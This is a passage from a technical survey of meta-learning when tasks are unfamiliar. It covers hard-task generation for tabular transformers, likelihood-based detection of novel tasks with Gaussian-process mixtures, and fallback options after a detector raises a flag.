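| Pendulum, initial | 0.648 | 0.634 | 0.627 |
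| Pendulum, generated | 0.672 | 0.669 | 0.660 |

The biggest gain, on generated sine waves, is weak evidence of robustness to unforeseen tasks, because the test tasks come from the method's own generator and only its learner trained on tasks like them. The results on initial tasks are a fairer comparison, and they show a small advantage. With a normal initial distribution for the pendulum, tail-risk training was slightly better, at 0.574 against 0.586.

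The method also needs numbers that describe each task, which aren't available in few-shot image classification. It can prepare only for tasks that those numbers can describe. For example, a generator that sets amplitude and phase can make sine waves with large amplitudes more common, but it cannot produce a parabola.

Peroni and colleagues' method for tables has more to vary, including the number of columns, the share of categorical ones and the design of the random network that generates the data. In each round, a search algorithm tries 100 generator settings and estimates the gap for each from 20 tables. The transformer then trains on tables from setting $i$ with probability

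$$q_i \propto p_i\, e^{\eta\,\delta_i},$$

where $\delta_i$ is the estimated gap, $p_i$ is the setting's probability in a reference distribution and $\eta$ controls how far training may depart from that reference. If two settings are equally likely in the reference, with gaps of 0.1 and 0.3 and $\eta = 5$, the second gets 73% of the tables.

They continued training TabPFN's second version on at most 90,000 such tables, less than 0.1% of its original training data. Across 236 real datasets, the mean area under the ROC curve rose from 0.878 to 0.885. Part of the gain came from fitting the reference distribution to real tables from the field of interest, which requires knowing something about the test tasks. Searching for hard tables without that knowledge raised the mean to 0.882 and helped on five of six benchmarks, but slightly lowered accuracy on engineering data.

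On foreign-exchange data, the full method gave no improvement at first. The generators produced tables with no structure over time, so no choice of settings came close to the real data. Adding a generator that produces such structure improved results modestly. The search for hard tasks had not found this missing kind of task, so people had to add it.

### Recognizing an unfamiliar task

If training can't cover every task, the learner can at least check whether a new task resembles the ones it has seen. The posterior probabilities aren't enough for this because they only compare the known modes, but a low likelihood of the support set under every mode suggests that the task is unfamiliar.

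Park, Almecija and colleagues (2022), in *Tractable Uncertainty-Aware Meta-Learning*, compute this likelihood for a neural network. They replace the network near a parameter setting $\theta_0$ with its linear approximation,

$$f(\theta, x) \approx f(\theta_0, x) + J(x)\,(\theta - \theta_0),$$

where $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to each parameter. A task then corresponds to a correction $\theta - \theta_0$, and meta-training learns a Gaussian distribution for these corrections, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Linear functions of Gaussian variables are Gaussian, so the labels $Y$ at any inputs $X$ follow

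$$Y \mid X \sim \mathcal{N}\big(J\mu,\; J\Sigma J^\top + \sigma^2 I\big),$$

with $\sigma^2$ as the noise variance. In this formula the method leaves out the fixed output at $\theta_0$ and lets $J\mu$ represent the average function. A distribution over functions with this property is a *Gaussian process*. Its likelihood and its predictions after seeing the support set have exact formulas, so adaptation needs no gradient steps.

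For a network with a million weights, $\Sigma$ would have a trillion entries, so the method keeps only the directions in parameter space that affect the outputs most and learns one variance for each.

A single Gaussian process can't describe separated modes well, so the method gives each mode $j$ its own mean and variances and combines them in an equal mixture:

$$p(Y \mid X) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathcal{N}\big(Y;\; J\mu_j,\; J\Sigma_j J^\top + \sigma^2 I\big).$$

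For each new task, the learner computes the likelihood of the support set under the mixture and flags the task if the likelihood is too low. It then picks the mode under which the support set is most likely and predicts with that mode's Gaussian process. Training finds the modes without labels, but the user chooses how many there are. The learner doesn't flag tasks when only the proportions of the modes change, since every task still belongs to a known mode.

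Suppose the learner on the line gets one reading of the task's solution, with noise of standard deviation 1. Readings from the mode around +5 then have a standard deviation of about 1.4. A task at +15 gives a reading about 7 standard deviations from that mode, which any sensible threshold would flag. A task at −1 is about 2.8 standard deviations from the nearest mode, so a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of familiar tasks would flag it too. Yet the common start does no worse on that task than in training, so a flag doesn't always mean the learner will do badly.

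A task can also escape detection. In the earlier example, the first three points from the cubic lie exactly on a line the learner knows, so their likelihood is as high as possible, and the task can be detected only after the fourth point.

Park and colleagues tested the detection of unfamiliar tasks. These were quadratics for learners trained on sine waves and lines, and both quadratics and lines for learners trained only on sine waves. The 2026 version of their paper compares the method with other learners that output probabilities. For five support examples, the table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that an unfamiliar task gets a higher score than a familiar one. PLATIPUS is a Bayesian version of MAML, and neural processes are networks that predict a distribution from the support set.

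| Method | Trained on sine waves | Trained on sine waves and lines |
|---|---|---|
| PLATIPUS | 0.820 | 0.668 |
| Conditional neural process | 0.999 | 0.509 |
| Transformer neural process | 0.996 | 0.522 |
| Mixture of Gaussian processes | 1.000 | 0.994 |

When the task distribution has one mode, several methods detect unfamiliar tasks almost perfectly, but with two modes the neural processes do little better than chance. Park and colleagues attribute this to the way neural processes compress the support set into a single summary, which makes a new kind of task hard to distinguish from another known mode.

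The mixture also predicted familiar curves far better than MAML, with an error of 0.0024 against 0.53 on the two-mode task distribution. But the tests used simple curves and small networks, and quadratics differ clearly from lines and sine waves. The method works only for regression, and nobody has shown that it detects unfamiliar tasks this reliably at larger scale.

For large language models, *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?* (2024) proposes a related check. The model generates further examples of the task from its own predictions, and a *p*-value measures how unusual the real data are compared with these examples. A low value suggests that the model cannot explain the data. On tables, text and images, the check separated tasks that Llama-2 7B and Gemma-2 9B could do from those they could not.

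### What to do after a flag

Flags are often false alarms when unfamiliar tasks are rare. If 1% of 10,000 tasks are unfamiliar, a detector that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others raises 99 correct flags and 495 false ones. The response to a flag therefore has to do little harm on a familiar task.

Collecting more examples usually meets that condition. If a task was rare in training, more examples let the evidence outweigh the prior. If the task was outside the support of the training distribution, more examples help only if the learner can represent the answer, which the learner given the cubic could not.

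Another option is to adapt for longer. On the line, a task at +15 is 19 away from the start at −4. With the step size used earlier, five gradient steps reduce the squared distance from 361 to 126, and 28 steps bring it below 1. A learner that adapts only through its input cannot do this unless someone fine-tunes its weights. Extra steps on a small support set also fit its noise. The traffic-light paper states that more adaptation steps should help, but suggests smaller step sizes or limits on how much the policy can change, and leaves testing to later work.

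The system can also switch to a general learner that makes no use of the training tasks. This is a serious option for tables. On TabPertNet, a benchmark of 70 datasets, boosted trees (CatBoost) scored 0.740 on Peroni and colleagues' normalized accuracy scale, and the original TabPFN scored 0.731. With enough labelled rows, a system can hold some back, test both methods on them and keep the better one, even without a flag. In optimization, classical algorithms were the steadier choice on new suites. Van der Schelling and colleagues also cite a method that was trained to choose among optimizers on one collection of functions and did not transfer to another. Its developers attributed the failure to the low similarity between the two collections.

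A general learner needs enough examples from each new task. When each task's solution is a point on a line and the noise has variance 1, averaging five readings estimates the solution with a mean squared error of 0.2, wherever the task lies. But no method can recover 60 weights from 20 examples without prior knowledge. In the earthquake study, training from scratch beat meta-learning on the unfamiliar tasks only when data were plentiful.

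When examples are scarce and the training tasks are a poor guide to the new task, an expert can supply the missing knowledge. The method of Mäkinen and colleagues uses expert feedback to place a new task among the training tasks according to its underlying mechanism. In their simulations, a single prior for all tasks and a prior based on correlations in the data both became less accurate as the new task grew less similar to the training tasks. The prior based on mechanisms stayed accurate, as long as the expert could tell which training tasks shared the new task's mechanism.
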